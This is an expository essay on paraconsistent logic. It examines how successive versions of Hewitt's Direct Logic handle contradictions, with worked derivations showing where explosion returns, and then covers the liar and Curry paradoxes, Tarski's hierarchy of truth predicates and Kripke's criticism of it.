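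In the February 2010 version of *Common sense for concurrency and inconsistency tolerance using Direct Logic*, Hewitt argues that this kind of division will not work for large software. Hewitt sees no obvious way to sort a system's code, manuals and use cases into parts that are both meaningful and consistent, and adds that nobody knows where the contradictions are. Hewitt grants that some consistent parts exist. Most are mathematical, and the others are small, make simplistic assumptions and typically contradict other such parts. One example is a theory of cooperating agents that Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proved consistent. It assumes that all agents share one clock and that no two make a choice at the same moment. Programs that communicate over the internet satisfy neither assumption.

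The objection fails for databases. A program can compute where the contradictions are from the constraints, so nobody has to know in advance. The consistent parts are also large. In the physicians dataset, 98 percent of more than 8 million facts conflict with nothing and therefore belong to the common core. Repairs may not be meaningful in Hewitt's sense, but they don't need to be, because a program uses them only to test answers.

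Software is harder because its contradictions often lie between general statements, such as a specification and a manual, and repairs need constraints that everyone accepts. The SUMO ontology had the same problem when its faulty sentence was an axiom. If the axioms contradict one another, no selection of facts is consistent with them, so the database has no repairs. The reasoner must then return to Rescher and Manor's subsets and allow axioms to be removed as well. But no algorithm can always determine whether a set of first-order sentences like SUMO's is consistent, and the prover E ran out of time on most of the small subsets that Schulz and colleagues tried. A program cannot realistically establish what follows from every maximal consistent subset of such a theory.

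It is still possible to reason from at least one consistent part. Pease and Schulz effectively do this when they check SUMO's proofs. They don't need to divide up the whole of SUMO, because the statements used in each proof form the part to be checked.

Dividing a system by subject works less well when the system wasn't designed to be divided that way. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for contradictions in a separate module for each individual. If only equipment can belong to a robot, the method finds the conflict in a module that records both that Bob is a person and that Bob belongs to a robot. But if the second statement is about "Bobby", and a third records that Bob and Bobby are the same, no module contains all three statements. The method then misses the conflict because each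 module looks consistent.

Cyc shows that people can build a large knowledge base out of meaningful contexts if they write it that way from the start, but not that anyone could later divide millions of lines of code and documentation the same way. The successes of chunk and permeate are in short arguments that experts already understand. Hewitt's objection therefore describes large software fairly, since none of these methods supplies the division he asks for there, but he gives no argument that such a division is impossible.

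## Direct Logic and its rules of inference

If nobody can divide a large software system into consistent parts, a reasoner has to work with the whole system, including its contradictions, so the rules of inference themselves must prevent explosion. *Formalizing common sense for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration* (Hewitt, 2008) presents Direct Logic as a minimal fix to classical logic for this purpose. Hewitt changed the rules over many revisions of the paper, so whether the fix works depends on the version. The February 2010 rules turned out to be explosive, for reasons explained in an August 2011 talk, and Hewitt tried to remove the cause in the December 2014 version.

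### What Direct Logic keeps and drops

All these versions keep disjunctive syllogism, double negation and De Morgan's laws, which swap "and" and "or" when a negation moves across them. They also keep reasoning by cases, in which C follows from "A or B" if it follows from A alone and from B alone. Hewitt drops disjunction introduction and the general rule of proof by contradiction.

Take a database with both entries about Employee 12 and two rules about the badge:

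1. Employee 12 is active.
2. Employee 12 is not active.
3. Employee 12 is not active, or badge 12 opens the door.
4. Employee 12 is active, or badge 12 does not open the door.

In Direct Logic, it follows from lines 1 and 3 that the badge opens the door, and from lines 2 and 4 that it does not. Neither conclusion follows in LP. Direct Logic therefore lets a contradiction spread through every rule that mentions the disputed fact. The advantage is that users can apply a rule without first finding out which records are consistent, and a new entry never cancels an old conclusion.

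Dropping disjunction introduction seems less arbitrary given what "or" means in this logic. In the February 2010 version, "A or B" is provable exactly when we can infer B from ¬A, and A from ¬B. The payroll entry does not let us infer "Employee 12 is on leave" from "Employee 12 is not active", so it does not support "Employee 12 is active or on leave". On this reading, a disjunction permits reasoning by elimination, and one fact is not enough for that. This comes close to the intuitive justification that Jaśkowski required. The restriction makes little practical difference for a simple query, since a program can search for active staff and staff on leave separately and merge the lists.

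Someone who knows both A and B may still infer A ∨ B. But Direct Logic keeps only one direction of absorption, the classical equivalence between A and A ∧ (A ∨ B). It allows the step from the longer sentence to the shorter one. The reverse step would let a reasoner turn A alone into A ∧ (A ∨ B), then discard the first half and keep A ∨ B.

### Inference in one direction

In classical logic, anyone who can infer B from A can also infer the contrapositive, ¬A from ¬B. Hewitt calls this automatic second inference a bug. For example, a dispatcher may infer a traffic jam from the fact that it is five o'clock on a weekday. If the roads are clear one evening, the dispatcher should not conclude that it isn't five o'clock, because a clock is better evidence of the time than traffic is. Hewitt makes the same point about Yossarian in *Catch-22*. Even if we accept the rule that whoever flies is crazy,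 we should not infer from "Yossarian is not crazy" that he does not fly. He may be flying anyway, in which case there is a conflict about whether he is crazy.

There is also a formal reason to drop the contrapositive, because it leads to explosion without any use of "or":

1. A. (Premise.)
2. From ¬B one may infer A. (A holds already, and an extra premise does not remove it.)
3. From ¬A one may infer B. (Contrapositive of line 2, with the double negation cancelled.)
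4. B. (From line 3 and the premise ¬A.)

Engineers sometimes want a failed prediction to count against the assumption behind it. Direct Logic has a separate connective for this, written A ⇒ B and called implication. Given A ⇒ B, one may infer B from A and ¬A from ¬B. An implication always provides the corresponding one-way inference, but the converse does not hold.

Writing a rule as an implication or as a one-way inference affects how far a contradiction spreads. Suppose every department agrees that Employee 12 is on probation, and a rule says that employees on probation are active. If the rule is an implication, the security desk's record that Employee 12 is not active implies that Employee 12 is not on probation, which creates a new contradiction about something nobody disputed. A one-way inference prevents this. But if the rule that active employees have badges is also one-way, a program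 can't use it to infer that Employee 9 is not active from the fact that Employee 9 has no badge. Whoever writes the rules has to decide, for each one, whether allowing such backward inferences is worth the risk of spreading contradictions.

### Quasi-classical logic

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter had already combined disjunctive syllogism with protection against explosion in 1995. Their quasi-classical logic keeps disjunction introduction but limits when a reasoner may use it. The reasoner first takes the premises apart with rules such as disjunctive syllogism and then builds longer sentences from the results. After using disjunction introduction, the reasoner may not go back to taking sentences apart.

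The office can therefore infer "Employee 12 is active or on leave" from the payroll entry, an inference Direct Logic does not allow. It can also infer "Employee 12 is active or earns nine million euros", but it cannot then combine that sentence with "Employee 12 is not active", so the four-line argument for explosion stops after line 3.

If a clerk copies this harmless conclusion into the database, it becomes a premise, and a later proof can break up the disjunction and derive the claim about the nine million euros. The conclusions of quasi-classical logic are therefore safe to read but not always safe to use as premises. Direct Logic never accepts the disjunction, and storing Direct Logic's conclusions lets a reasoner derive nothing new. This is an advantage under Feferman's test of sustained reasoning, provided that the rest of the logic is sound enough to use.

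### The core rules of 2011

Eric Kao, one of the developers of the compiled database rules described earlier, set out the part of Direct Logic that deals with "and", "or" and "not". Kao and Hewitt (2011), in *Two sources of explosion*, list these rules:

- **Resolution:** from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, infer B ∨ C. Either B or C may be missing, which gives disjunctive syllogism.
- **Restricted disjunction introduction:** from A and B, infer A ∨ B.
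- **Conjunction rules:** from A ∧ B, infer A; from A and B, infer A ∧ B.
- **Substitution:** replace any part of a sentence by an equivalent according to De Morgan's laws, double negation, idempotence (A ∨ A and A ∧ A are each equivalent to A), or distribution.

Distribution lets one exchange C ∨ (A ∧ B) with (C ∨ A) ∧ (C ∨ B), and C ∧ (A ∨ B) with (C ∧ A) ∨ (C ∧ B). Both of the derivations below depend on it.

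The slides state without proof that these core rules are not explosive, but a short argument that is not on the slides confirms it. None of the rules can bring a new simple sentence into a proof. Resolution and the conjunction rules only rearrange or remove what the premises contain, restricted disjunction introduction joins two sentences that are already in the proof, and every permitted substitution keeps the same simple sentences. So if the only premises are "Employee 12 is active" and its negation, every conclusion is about whether Employee 12 is active, and none can mention a salary.

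The argument shows that a contradiction cannot spread to sentences that appear nowhere in the premises, but it doesn't show how far one can spread among the sentences that do appear there. In the badge example, the contradiction spread to a sentence about the door.

These rules also never prove "A or not A". Kao and Hewitt asked whether one could safely add it or a weak form of proof by contradiction.

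### Two additions that restore explosion

Kao and Hewitt first add excluded middle, "A or not A" for every sentence A, and derive an arbitrary B from a contradiction:

1. A. (Premise.)
2. ¬A. (Premise.)
3. (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ ¬(A ∧ ¬B). (Excluded middle.)
4. (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬¬B. (De Morgan.)
5. (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ ¬A ∨ B. (Double negation.)
6. (A ∨ ¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬A ∨ B). (Distribution.)
7. A ∨ ¬A ∨ B. (First half of line 6.)
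8. A ∨ B. (From lines 7 and 1, by resolution.)
9. B. (From lines 8 and 2, by resolution.)

The new subject matter enters at line 3, where excluded middle lets the reasoner introduce any B. Line 8 does not depend on the premise ¬A, so excluded middle also restores disjunction introduction, the rule that Direct Logic was supposed to omit.

Leaving out excluded middle is not enough to prevent explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intuitionist logic rejects the principle and is still explosive. The slides, citing a working paper by Kao and Michael Genesereth, report that one may add "A or not A" to the core rules for simple sentences without causing explosion. Line 3, however, uses the principle for a compound sentence.

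The other addition is self-refutation: if a sentence proves its own negation, then it is false. This seems much weaker than classical proof by contradiction, because the sentence has to lead to its own negation and not just to some contradiction in the premises. Kao and Hewitt use the sentence (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∧ (A ∨ B), which denies both A and B and then asserts that one of them holds. It refutes itself as follows:

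1. (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∧ (A ∨ B). (Supposition.)
2. ¬A ∧ ¬B. (First half.)
3. A ∨ B. (Second half.)
4. (A ∨ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B). (From lines 3 and 2, by restricted disjunction introduction.)
5. ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B). (Double negation and De Morgan, applied to each half.)
6. ¬((¬A ∧ ¬B) ∧ (A ∨ B)). (De Morgan.)

Some of the slides misprint the first "and" in this sentence as "or". The misprinted sentence means that exactly one of A and B holds, which is consistent, so it does not refute itself.

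With the rule of self-refutation, line 6 now holds without any supposition, and a contradiction again proves everything:

1. A. (Premise.)
2. ¬A. (Premise.)
3. ¬((¬A ∧ ¬B) ∧ (A ∨ B)). (Self-refutation.)
4. A ∨ B ∨ ¬(A ∨ B). (De Morgan and double negation.)
5. A ∨ B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B). (De Morgan.)
6. (A ∨ B ∨ ¬A) ∧ (A ∨ B ∨ ¬B). (Distribution.)
7. A ∨ B ∨ ¬A. (First half of line 6.)
8. A ∨ B. (From lines 7 and 1, by resolution.)
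9. B. (From lines 8 and 2, by resolution.)

Line 4 is excluded middle for the sentence A ∨ B, so the rest of the proof is much the same as before. The two sources of explosion are closely related. With restricted disjunction introduction, "A and not A" also refutes itself, and its negation is equivalent to "A or not A", so self-refutation yields excluded middle for every sentence.

Kao and Hewitt add that quasi-classical logic becomes explosive in the same way if it gains either principle.

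### The version of February 2010

The February 2010 text proved excluded middle as a theorem, under the name "Splitting by Negation", and quoted the mathematician David Hilbert's remark that taking the principle from mathematicians would be like forbidding astronomers the telescope. It also used self-refutation in several proofs. The logic was explosive because it kept disjunctive syllogism and distribution alongside these two principles.

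The mistake was easy to make because excluded middle fits the 2010 reading of "or". "A or not A" requires only that one can infer ¬A from ¬A, and A from ¬¬A, and few would dispute either. Distribution does not fit that reading. Applied to excluded middle for A ∧ ¬B, it yields A ∨ ¬A ∨ B, which on the 2010 reading requires that B follow from A and ¬A. A logician who reads "or" this way has to restrict distribution, but Hewitt listed it among the equivalences to keep.

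The same conflict affects a procedure that Hewitt gave in 2010 for deciding which inferences hold among sentences built from "and", "or", "not" and implication. To test A ∨ ¬A ∨ B, the procedure checks whether B follows from A and ¬A. If B follows, the logic is explosive, and if it doesn't, the procedure rejects a sentence that can be proved from the theorems in the same text.

By August 2011, according to Kao and Hewitt, Direct Logic had left out excluded middle and replaced self-refutation with a weaker rule.

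### Catch-22 and the moon

Hewitt's standard example of a useful inconsistent theory comes from Heller's novel. The December 2014 version uses these premises:

- **Policy 1:** Whoever is sane is obliged to fly.
- **Policy 2:** Whoever is obliged to fly flies.
- **Policy 3:** Whoever is crazy is not obliged to fly.
- **Observation 1:** Whoever is neither obliged to fly nor flying is sane.
- **Observation 2:** Whoever flies is crazy.
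- **Observation 3:** Whoever is sane and not obliged to fly does not fly.
- **Observation 4:** Yossarian is sane.
- **Background:** The moon is not obliged to fly.

The contradiction about whether Yossarian flies takes five steps to derive. Yossarian is sane, so he is obliged to fly (Policy 1) and therefore flies (Policy 2). Anyone who flies is crazy (Observation 2), so Yossarian is crazy and therefore not obliged to fly (Policy 3). Because he is sane and not obliged to fly, he does not fly (Observation 3).

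In 2010 Hewitt had derived "Yossarian flies" differently, using the rule of self-refutation. If Yossarian does not fly, then he is sane, so he is obliged to fly, so he flies. "Yossarian does not fly" thus proves its own negation. The later version derives the same conclusion directly from Yossarian's sanity, without that dangerous rule.

Hewitt's claim that Direct Logic keeps the moon from flying is wrong for these premises. Hewitt writes them as implications, which carry their contrapositives, and the appendix to the same text supplies every rule that the following derivation needs. The derivation itself is a check on Hewitt's claim and is not part of Hewitt's text:

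1. The moon is not obliged to fly. (Background.)
2. If the moon is not obliged to fly, it is not sane. (Contrapositive of Policy 1.)
3. The moon is not sane. (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. If the moon is not sane, it is not the case that it is neither obliged to fly nor flying. (Contrapositive of Observation 1.)
5. It is not the case that the moon is neither obliged to fly nor flying. (From lines 3 and 4.)
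6. The moon is obliged to fly, or it flies. (De Morgan and double negation.)
7. The moon flies. (From lines 1 and 6, by disjunctive syllogism.)

One of Hewitt's endnotes says that, because the premises use such a strong form of implication, one can also infer that Yossarian is not sane. No premise has "not sane" as its conclusion, so this inference must use a contrapositive. Line 3, about the moon, follows in the same way.

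Another endnote offers a more cautious version, with one-way inferences in place of the implications. It works under the core rules of 2011. The only fact about the moon is that it is not obliged to fly, and no premise applies to that fact alone. Observation 1 would also need the fact that the moon does not fly, which is not given. The contradiction about Yossarian is still derivable, because its proof uses the inferences only in the forward direction. This is the best case for direct inference in any of Hewitt's examples, so it is odd that he confined it to an endnote.

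One could also repair the premises. In the 2010 version, Observation 1 covered only those who are able to fly. That condition, which the later version omits, would have excluded the moon from the argument even in classical logic.

### The rules for implication in 2014

In the 2014 text, Hewitt explicitly rejects excluded middle, credits Kao with the reason, and gives a short version of the derivation above. The text also replaces self-refutation with "inconsistency-robust proof by contradiction", which requires the implication A ⇒ (B ∧ ¬B) to infer ¬A.

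Whether this is safe depends on which implications the logic proves. The appendix contains a rule called reiteration, by which every sentence implies itself. Together the two rules give back excluded middle, in a derivation that is again not Hewitt's:

1. (A ∧ ¬A) ⇒ (A ∧ ¬A). (Reiteration.)
2. ¬(A ∧ ¬A). (Inconsistency-robust proof by contradiction.)
3. ¬A ∨ A. (De Morgan and double negation.)

Since A can be any sentence, including a compound one, Kao and Hewitt's first derivation applies and the logic explodes. The appendix also allows a shorter derivation of "A or not A", because one of its rules leads from A ⇒ B to "B or not A" and can be applied to A ⇒ A.

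Restricting proof by contradiction further would not solve the problem, because the rules for implication also bring back disjunction introduction. For this we need a rule that Hewitt calls dropping, which removes an unwanted part of an implication's conclusion:

1. (¬A ∧ ¬B) ⇒ (¬A ∧ ¬B). (Reiteration.)
2. (¬A ∧ ¬B) ⇒ ¬A. (Dropping.)
3. ¬¬A ⇒ ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). (Contrapositive.)
4. A ⇒ (A ∨ B). (De Morgan and double negation.)

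Disjunction introduction lets one infer "A or B" from A, for any B. Given ¬A as well, one may then infer B. This is the four-line argument for explosion, the result that a contradiction implies every proposition. The step from "A and B" to A is harmless, but the contrapositive of this step infers "¬A or ¬B" from ¬A, which is disjunction introduction. A logic that excludes disjunction introduction therefore cannot both treat the step as an implication and allow every implication to be contraposed.

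Giving up reiteration would block these derivations but not every similar one. The appendix states disjunctive syllogism as an implication, (¬A ∧ (A ∨ B)) ⇒ B. Its contrapositive leads from ¬B to A ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B), and distribution then gives A ∨ ¬B, which is disjunction introduction again. If Hewitt wants to keep disjunctive syllogism and the usual equivalences, at least two of the rules for implication have to change.

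The table compares the versions. "Derivable" means that the other rules bring a principle back although the text excludes it.

| Principle | February 2010 | Core rules, August 2011 | December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | yes | yes | yes |
| "A or B" from A alone | derivable | no | derivable |
| "A or B" from A and B | yes | yes | yes |
| Excluded middle | yes | no | derivable |
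| Self-refutation | yes | no | replaced by a rule about implication |
| Contrapositive of an implication | yes | no separate implication | yes |
| Explosive | yes | no | yes |

The explosion in the last column also undoes the cautious version of Catch-22. Excluded middle for the single sentence "the moon flies" is enough to prove again that the moon flies. If the moon does not fly, it is sane by Observation 1, and so obliged to fly by Policy 1. Reasoning by cases then gives "the moon flies or is obliged to fly". Since the moon is not obliged to fly, it follows that it flies.

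Hewitt's abstract for another version of the paper, with "information coordination" in its title, still lists the Boolean equivalences and inconsistency-robust proof by contradiction among the inferences that hold. It does not mention reiteration or dropping, so it does not show whether that version repaired the rules for implication.

### Importing classical mathematics

Programmers need ordinary mathematics, which constantly uses excluded middle and proof by contradiction. Hewitt therefore keeps a classical part of Direct Logic for mathematics. He justifies this on the grounds that mathematicians overwhelmingly believe mathematics is consistent. Another rule makes every theorem of mathematics available in every other theory, including inconsistent ones.

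This rule is risky even if we combine it only with the core rules of 2011. Suppose the payroll manual contains a slip, "12 + 13 = 26", and the database lists Employee 12's salary as 40,000 euros. The following steps, which are not in Hewitt's text, lead to a familiar result:

1. 12 + 13 = 26. (From the manual.)
2. 12 + 13 ≠ 26, or 40,000 = 9,000,000. (A theorem of classical mathematics, because its first half is true.)
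3. 40,000 = 9,000,000. (From lines 1 and 2, by disjunctive syllogism.)
4. Employee 12 earns 9,000,000 euros. (From line 3 and the salary entry.)

The reasoner never uses disjunction introduction inside the inconsistent theory. The classical proof of line 2 has already used it, and the import rule adds only the result to the theory. The import rule would be safe only if no document in the system contradicted a mathematical theorem, which is unlikely for the documentation of large software.

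Hewitt describes a similar danger with probabilities. If one can infer B from A, then B should be at least as probable as A. In the Catch-22 example, this principle makes it almost certain that Yossarian is obliged to fly, that he flies, that he is crazy and that he is not obliged to fly. Since he is also sane, it is almost certain that he does not fly. The probability that he flies is therefore close to both 1 and 0, from which one can infer in the theory that 1 is approximately 0. Hewitt regards such results as potentially much more serious than ordinary contradictions. In an endnote, he suggests making the calculations run in one direction, so that nobody can immediately equate the two numbers, but he doesn't discuss there what happens when the theory also imports the theorem that 1 and 0 are different.

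### What is known about non-triviality

In Belnap's logic or LP, a single assignment of truth values is enough to disprove explosion. Direct Logic has no comparable truth tables. Its semantics consists of arguments for and against propositions, and arguments about those arguments. Hewitt's example is a dispute between a team connected with NASA, which argued that a bacterium could live on arsenic, and the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield, who argued that the team's work had not shown this. Direct Logic can express Redfield's position as an argument that the team's argument fails, which is different from an argument that arsenic cannot support life.

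This fits Hewitt's modest description of the logic as a bookkeeping system that "doesn't tell you what to do when an inconsistency is derived". However, the logic is non-trivial only if some sentence has no argument in its favour, and listing arguments in this way does not show that such a sentence exists. The 2011 conference version still lists inconsistency robustness under "Work to be done".

The positive results therefore concern only the core rules for "and", "or" and "not", with or without excluded middle for simple sentences. The larger system adds implication, "all" and "some", statements about its own proofs, and a way of turning stored text into propositions. None of these texts proves that the larger system is non-trivial, and under the implication rules printed in 2014, any theory that contains a contradiction is trivial.

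A personnel office could still use the core rules and write its own rules as one-way inferences. A conclusion could then mention only what some entry or rule already mentions, so a contradiction about Employee 12 could never produce a salary figure that appears nowhere in the data. The office would have to do its arithmetic separately and enter the results one at a time.

Kao and Hewitt also asked how much stronger such a system could become. They proposed looking for a largest possible set of classical inference rules that does not explode. They left open whether a finite list of rules could generate such a set, whether a program could decide what follows from it, and how many such sets there are.

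## Self-reference and the classical hierarchy of metatheories

Hewitt wants Direct Logic to cover documents that describe one another, so a theory needs sentences about sentences. A personnel manual might contain "Every sentence on the leave page is true". Such sentences can produce a contradiction even when every record in the database is correct. The standard remedy comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who kept classical logic but discussed the truth of a theory's sentences only in a stronger theory above it. Hewitt considers this remedy unsuitable for software engineering.

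### How a sentence can be about itself

The simplest way to make a sentence refer to itself is to name it. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) gives the name "Jack" to the string of words "Jack is short". The result is a meaningful sentence about its own length. There is no vicious circle, because anyone may name a string of words before interpreting it.

Arithmetic has no such nicknames, but its numbers can represent text. A computer file is a string of zeros and ones, which is also a number in binary notation. Every sentence therefore has a number, called its code. Claims about text, such as "this list of sentences is a proof", become claims about the arithmetical properties of codes.

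Under the usual codings, a sentence cannot simply contain its own code, because the code is larger than any number written out in the sentence. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference*, a set of lecture notes, gets round this with a device from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Take the phrase "gives an unapproved sentence when put after its own quotation", and do what it describes:

"Gives an unapproved sentence when put after its own quotation" gives an unapproved sentence when put after its own quotation.

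The sentence "'yields an unapproved sentence when put after its own quotation' yields an unapproved sentence when put after its own quotation" refers to itself, although it contains neither "this sentence" nor a name for itself. Putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces that same sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when nobody has approved it. The same construction works for any other property in place of "unapproved".

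The proof uses substitution because formal languages don't build sentences by placing a phrase after a quotation. Let sub(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable x with the number n in the formula whose code is n. If "x is even" has the code 350, then sub(350) is the code of "350 is even". Let φ be any property the theory can express.

1. Let θ(x) be the formula "the sentence with code sub(x) has the property φ".
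2. θ(x) is a piece of text, so it has a code. Call this code k.
3. Let ψ be the sentence θ(k), which reads "the sentence with code sub(k) has the property φ".
4. By definition, sub(k) is the code of the sentence that results from putting k for x in θ(x). That sentence is ψ.
5. So ψ holds if and only if ψ has the property φ.

The fixed-point theorem says that for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. The lecture notes prove it for Q, a very weak theory of arithmetic. Kripke concludes that self-referential sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic, so declaring them meaningless does not avoid the paradoxes below.

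### The liar and Tarski's theorem

We write T(⌜A⌝) for "A is true". The truth schema is the principle that T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of the language. It seems too obvious to need a defence, but applying the fixed-point theorem to "is not true" gives a liar sentence, λ:

1. λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). (Fixed-point theorem.)
2. T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ. (Truth schema.)
3. T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. T(⌜λ⌝) ∨ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). (Excluded middle.)
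5. T(⌜λ⌝) ∧ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). (From lines 3 and 4, since each half of line 4 yields the other.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states Tarski's theorem: any classical theory that extends arithmetic and contains the truth schema for all its own sentences is inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot define truth for all the sentences of its own language. Kripke stresses that a classical language can still describe its own grammar and define truth for restricted classes of its sentences.

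In a logic without explosion, line 5 need not make every sentence provable. LP, for example, can give λ the value *both*, and claims about unrelated matters, such as someone's salary, do not follow.

### Curry's paradox

Another self-referential sentence lets us derive the salary claim without first deriving a contradiction. Let B be "Employee 12 earns nine million euros", and let C be the sentence "If C is true, then B", which the fixed-point theorem also supplies.

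1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then if C is true, B. (This is what C means, by the truth schema.)
3. B. (From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. If C is true, then B. (Lines 1 to 3 derived B from the supposition, which we now drop.)
5. C is true. (Line 4 is C itself, so the truth schema applies.)
6. B. (From lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens.)

B can be any sentence, so the theory is trivial. The argument doesn't use negation, so giving up explosion doesn't stop it. It also doesn't need the full truth schema, because line 2 uses only the step from "C is true" to C, and line 5 uses only the principle that any proved sentence is true.

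According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), the logician Haskell Curry published the first version of the paradox in 1942, for theories of properties. Peter Geach and Martin Löb each gave a version for truth in 1955. Löb credited a referee, now known to be Leon Henkin, who had noticed the paradox in Löb's proof of a theorem about provability.

A logician who wants to keep both the truth schema and sentences like C has to weaken "if", for example by giving up modus ponens, which the argument uses at lines 3 and 6, or contraction, the principle that a supposition used twice counts the same as one used once. The argument uses line 1 twice, to obtain the conditional at line 2 and to apply it at line 3. LP's original conditional blocks the paradox because it lacks modus ponens. But the stronger conditional that logicians add to LP, so that the personnel office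 can apply its rules, permits every step above, so LP with that conditional and the truth schema proves every sentence.

### Building the hierarchy

Tarski's solution keeps classical logic, including its "if", and divides the word "true" into levels. The base language, L₀, can describe the office's employees, badges, numbers and text, but not truth. The next language, L₁, adds a predicate "true₁" that applies to the sentences of L₀. L₂ adds "true₂", which applies to the sentences of L₁ and L₀, and so on.

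| Language | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | employees, badges, numbers, text | Employee 12 is active. |
| L₁ | truth for sentences of L₀ | "Employee 12 is active" is true₁. |
| L₂ | truth for sentences of L₁ and L₀ | "'Employee 12 is active' is true₁" is true₂. |

The manual contains the sentence "Every sentence on the leave page is true". If the leave page contains only sentences about holidays, they belong to L₀, and the manual's sentence belongs to L₁ and uses "true₁". If an editor then adds "Every sentence on the badge page is true" to the leave page, the added sentence belongs to L₁, so the manual's sentence has to use "true₂" and move up to L₂, even though nobody has edited it.

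The liar sentence no longer produces a contradiction. The fixed-point theorem still gives L₁ a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true₁", but that sentence contains "true₁" and so does not belong to L₀. Since "true₁" applies only to sentences of L₀, the sentence is not true₁, which makes it true₂. Curry's sentence becomes "If this sentence is true₁, then B". Its antecedent is false for the same reason, so the conditional is true₂ and B does not follow.

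The hierarchy gives every sentence an instance of the truth schema in some language and keeps every classical rule in every language. Tarski also showed how to define each truth predicate in a sufficiently strong higher language, so a theorist doesn't have to add assumptions about truth.

However, levels prevent paradox only if the hierarchy has a lowest one. In 1985 Stephen Yablo found a paradox in which no sentence refers to itself. It uses an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "no later sentence on this list is true". If one of them were true, every later sentence would be untrue. But then the next sentence would be true, since no sentence after it would be true. So no sentence on the list is true, which makes the first one true. If the hierarchy descended forever, each sentence could be one level above the next, and the list would obey Tarski's rule.

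The hierarchy also does not protect against conflicting records. If L₀ contains both entries about Employee 12, classical logic makes L₀ and every language above it trivial. Conflicting records and paradoxes of truth are separate problems, and an office could deal with both by using an inconsistency-robust logic at every level of a hierarchy.

### Speakers and documents that comment on each other

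Most logicians now find an explicit hierarchy too drastic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kripke begins his influential criticism by observing that English has one word "true", not a numbered series of such words. A defender of the hierarchy can reply that the word is ambiguous and that speakers attach a level to it without mentioning the number.

Kripke answers that speakers often couldn't know which level to attach. His example is the assertion "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false," which needs a level above everything Nixon said on the subject. But Nixon may have said that an aide was telling the truth when calling John Dean, the White House counsel, a liar. The level of that remark depends on what the aide said, which depends on what Dean said, and so on. A speaker who guesses too low leaves out some of the utterances the assertion was supposed to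 cover.

No guess is high enough if Dean makes this assertion and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's assertion. Dean's must then be at a higher level than Nixon's, and Nixon's at a higher level than Dean's. Yet a listener can often work out who is right:

1. Suppose Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate, and it is true.
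2. Then Nixon's assertion is false, whatever we think of Dean's.
3. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false too, Dean's assertion is true.
4. If Nixon said anything true about Watergate, Dean's assertion is false.

In other circumstances, ordinary remarks of this kind do lead to paradox. Suppose Jones asserts that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones's other statements are all true, and Nixon's other statements are half true and half false, then Jones's assertion is true if and only if it is false. The paradox can't be detected from the wording of the assertion alone, and neither speaker need be aware of it. Even Bertrand Russell missed such a paradox when he asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether Moore always told the truth. Moore answered "no", and Russell is said to have regarded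 this answer as Moore's only falsehood. But if everything else Moore said was true, the answer was paradoxical.

Kripke concludes that the facts should determine a statement's level, and that any language allowing this must also allow sentences that may turn out to be paradoxical. Tarski's fixed levels remove this risk, but they also exclude the harmless cases.

The September 2009 revision of *Common sense for concurrency and strong paraconsistency using unstratified inference and reflection* (Hewitt, 2008) quotes a similar complaint that Feferman made in 1984. Feferman wrote that natural language is full of self-referential expressions that seem harmless, and that Tarski's framework excludes all of them. "All" is too strong, because coding makes sentences about their own text, such as "This sentence has five words", available even in L₀. The harmless sentences that the hierarchy excludes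 are those about their own truth, or about the truth of sentences that comment on them in turn.

Hewitt argues that large software systems also contain many of the sentences that the hierarchy excludes, because code, documentation and use cases refer to one another. Programs check running code against its documentation and find web services by searching their descriptions. Test generators derive use cases from code and documentation, and other tools produce code from documentation or by generalizing from use cases.

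These examples are weaker than the claim. A program that checks code against a manual compares two texts, and a test generator reads one text and writes another. Neither task requires two documents that contain statements about each other's truth. Hewitt also lists as a defect of first-order logic that different theories cannot refer to each other's inferences. But two classical theories can each describe the other's proofs, because a proof is a list of sentences and so has a code. However, a consistent classical theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves holds, and Löb's theorem makes this limit exact.

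The complaint has more force when documents make claims about each other's truth. Suppose the personnel manual contains "Every comment in the program is true", and a comment in the program reads "The manual contains at least one false sentence". No assignment of levels fits both sentences. If the manual also gives the wrong number of holidays, the comment is true, and so is the manual's sentence, provided the other comments are true. If everything else in both texts is correct, the two sentences form a paradox. A system with thousands of authors could easily contain such a pair, though Hewitt does not cite one.

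### Letting a computer assign the levels

A defender of the hierarchy can answer part of this criticism by having a program manage the levels. Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs, already do something similar for types. A type is roughly a kind of object, such as the natural numbers. Types are objects too, so they also need a type, but a type of all types that included itself would risk a paradox similar to Russell's. According to its language reference, the proof assistant Lean prevents this by sorting types into universes with numbered levels, where each universe is an element only of the next larger one.

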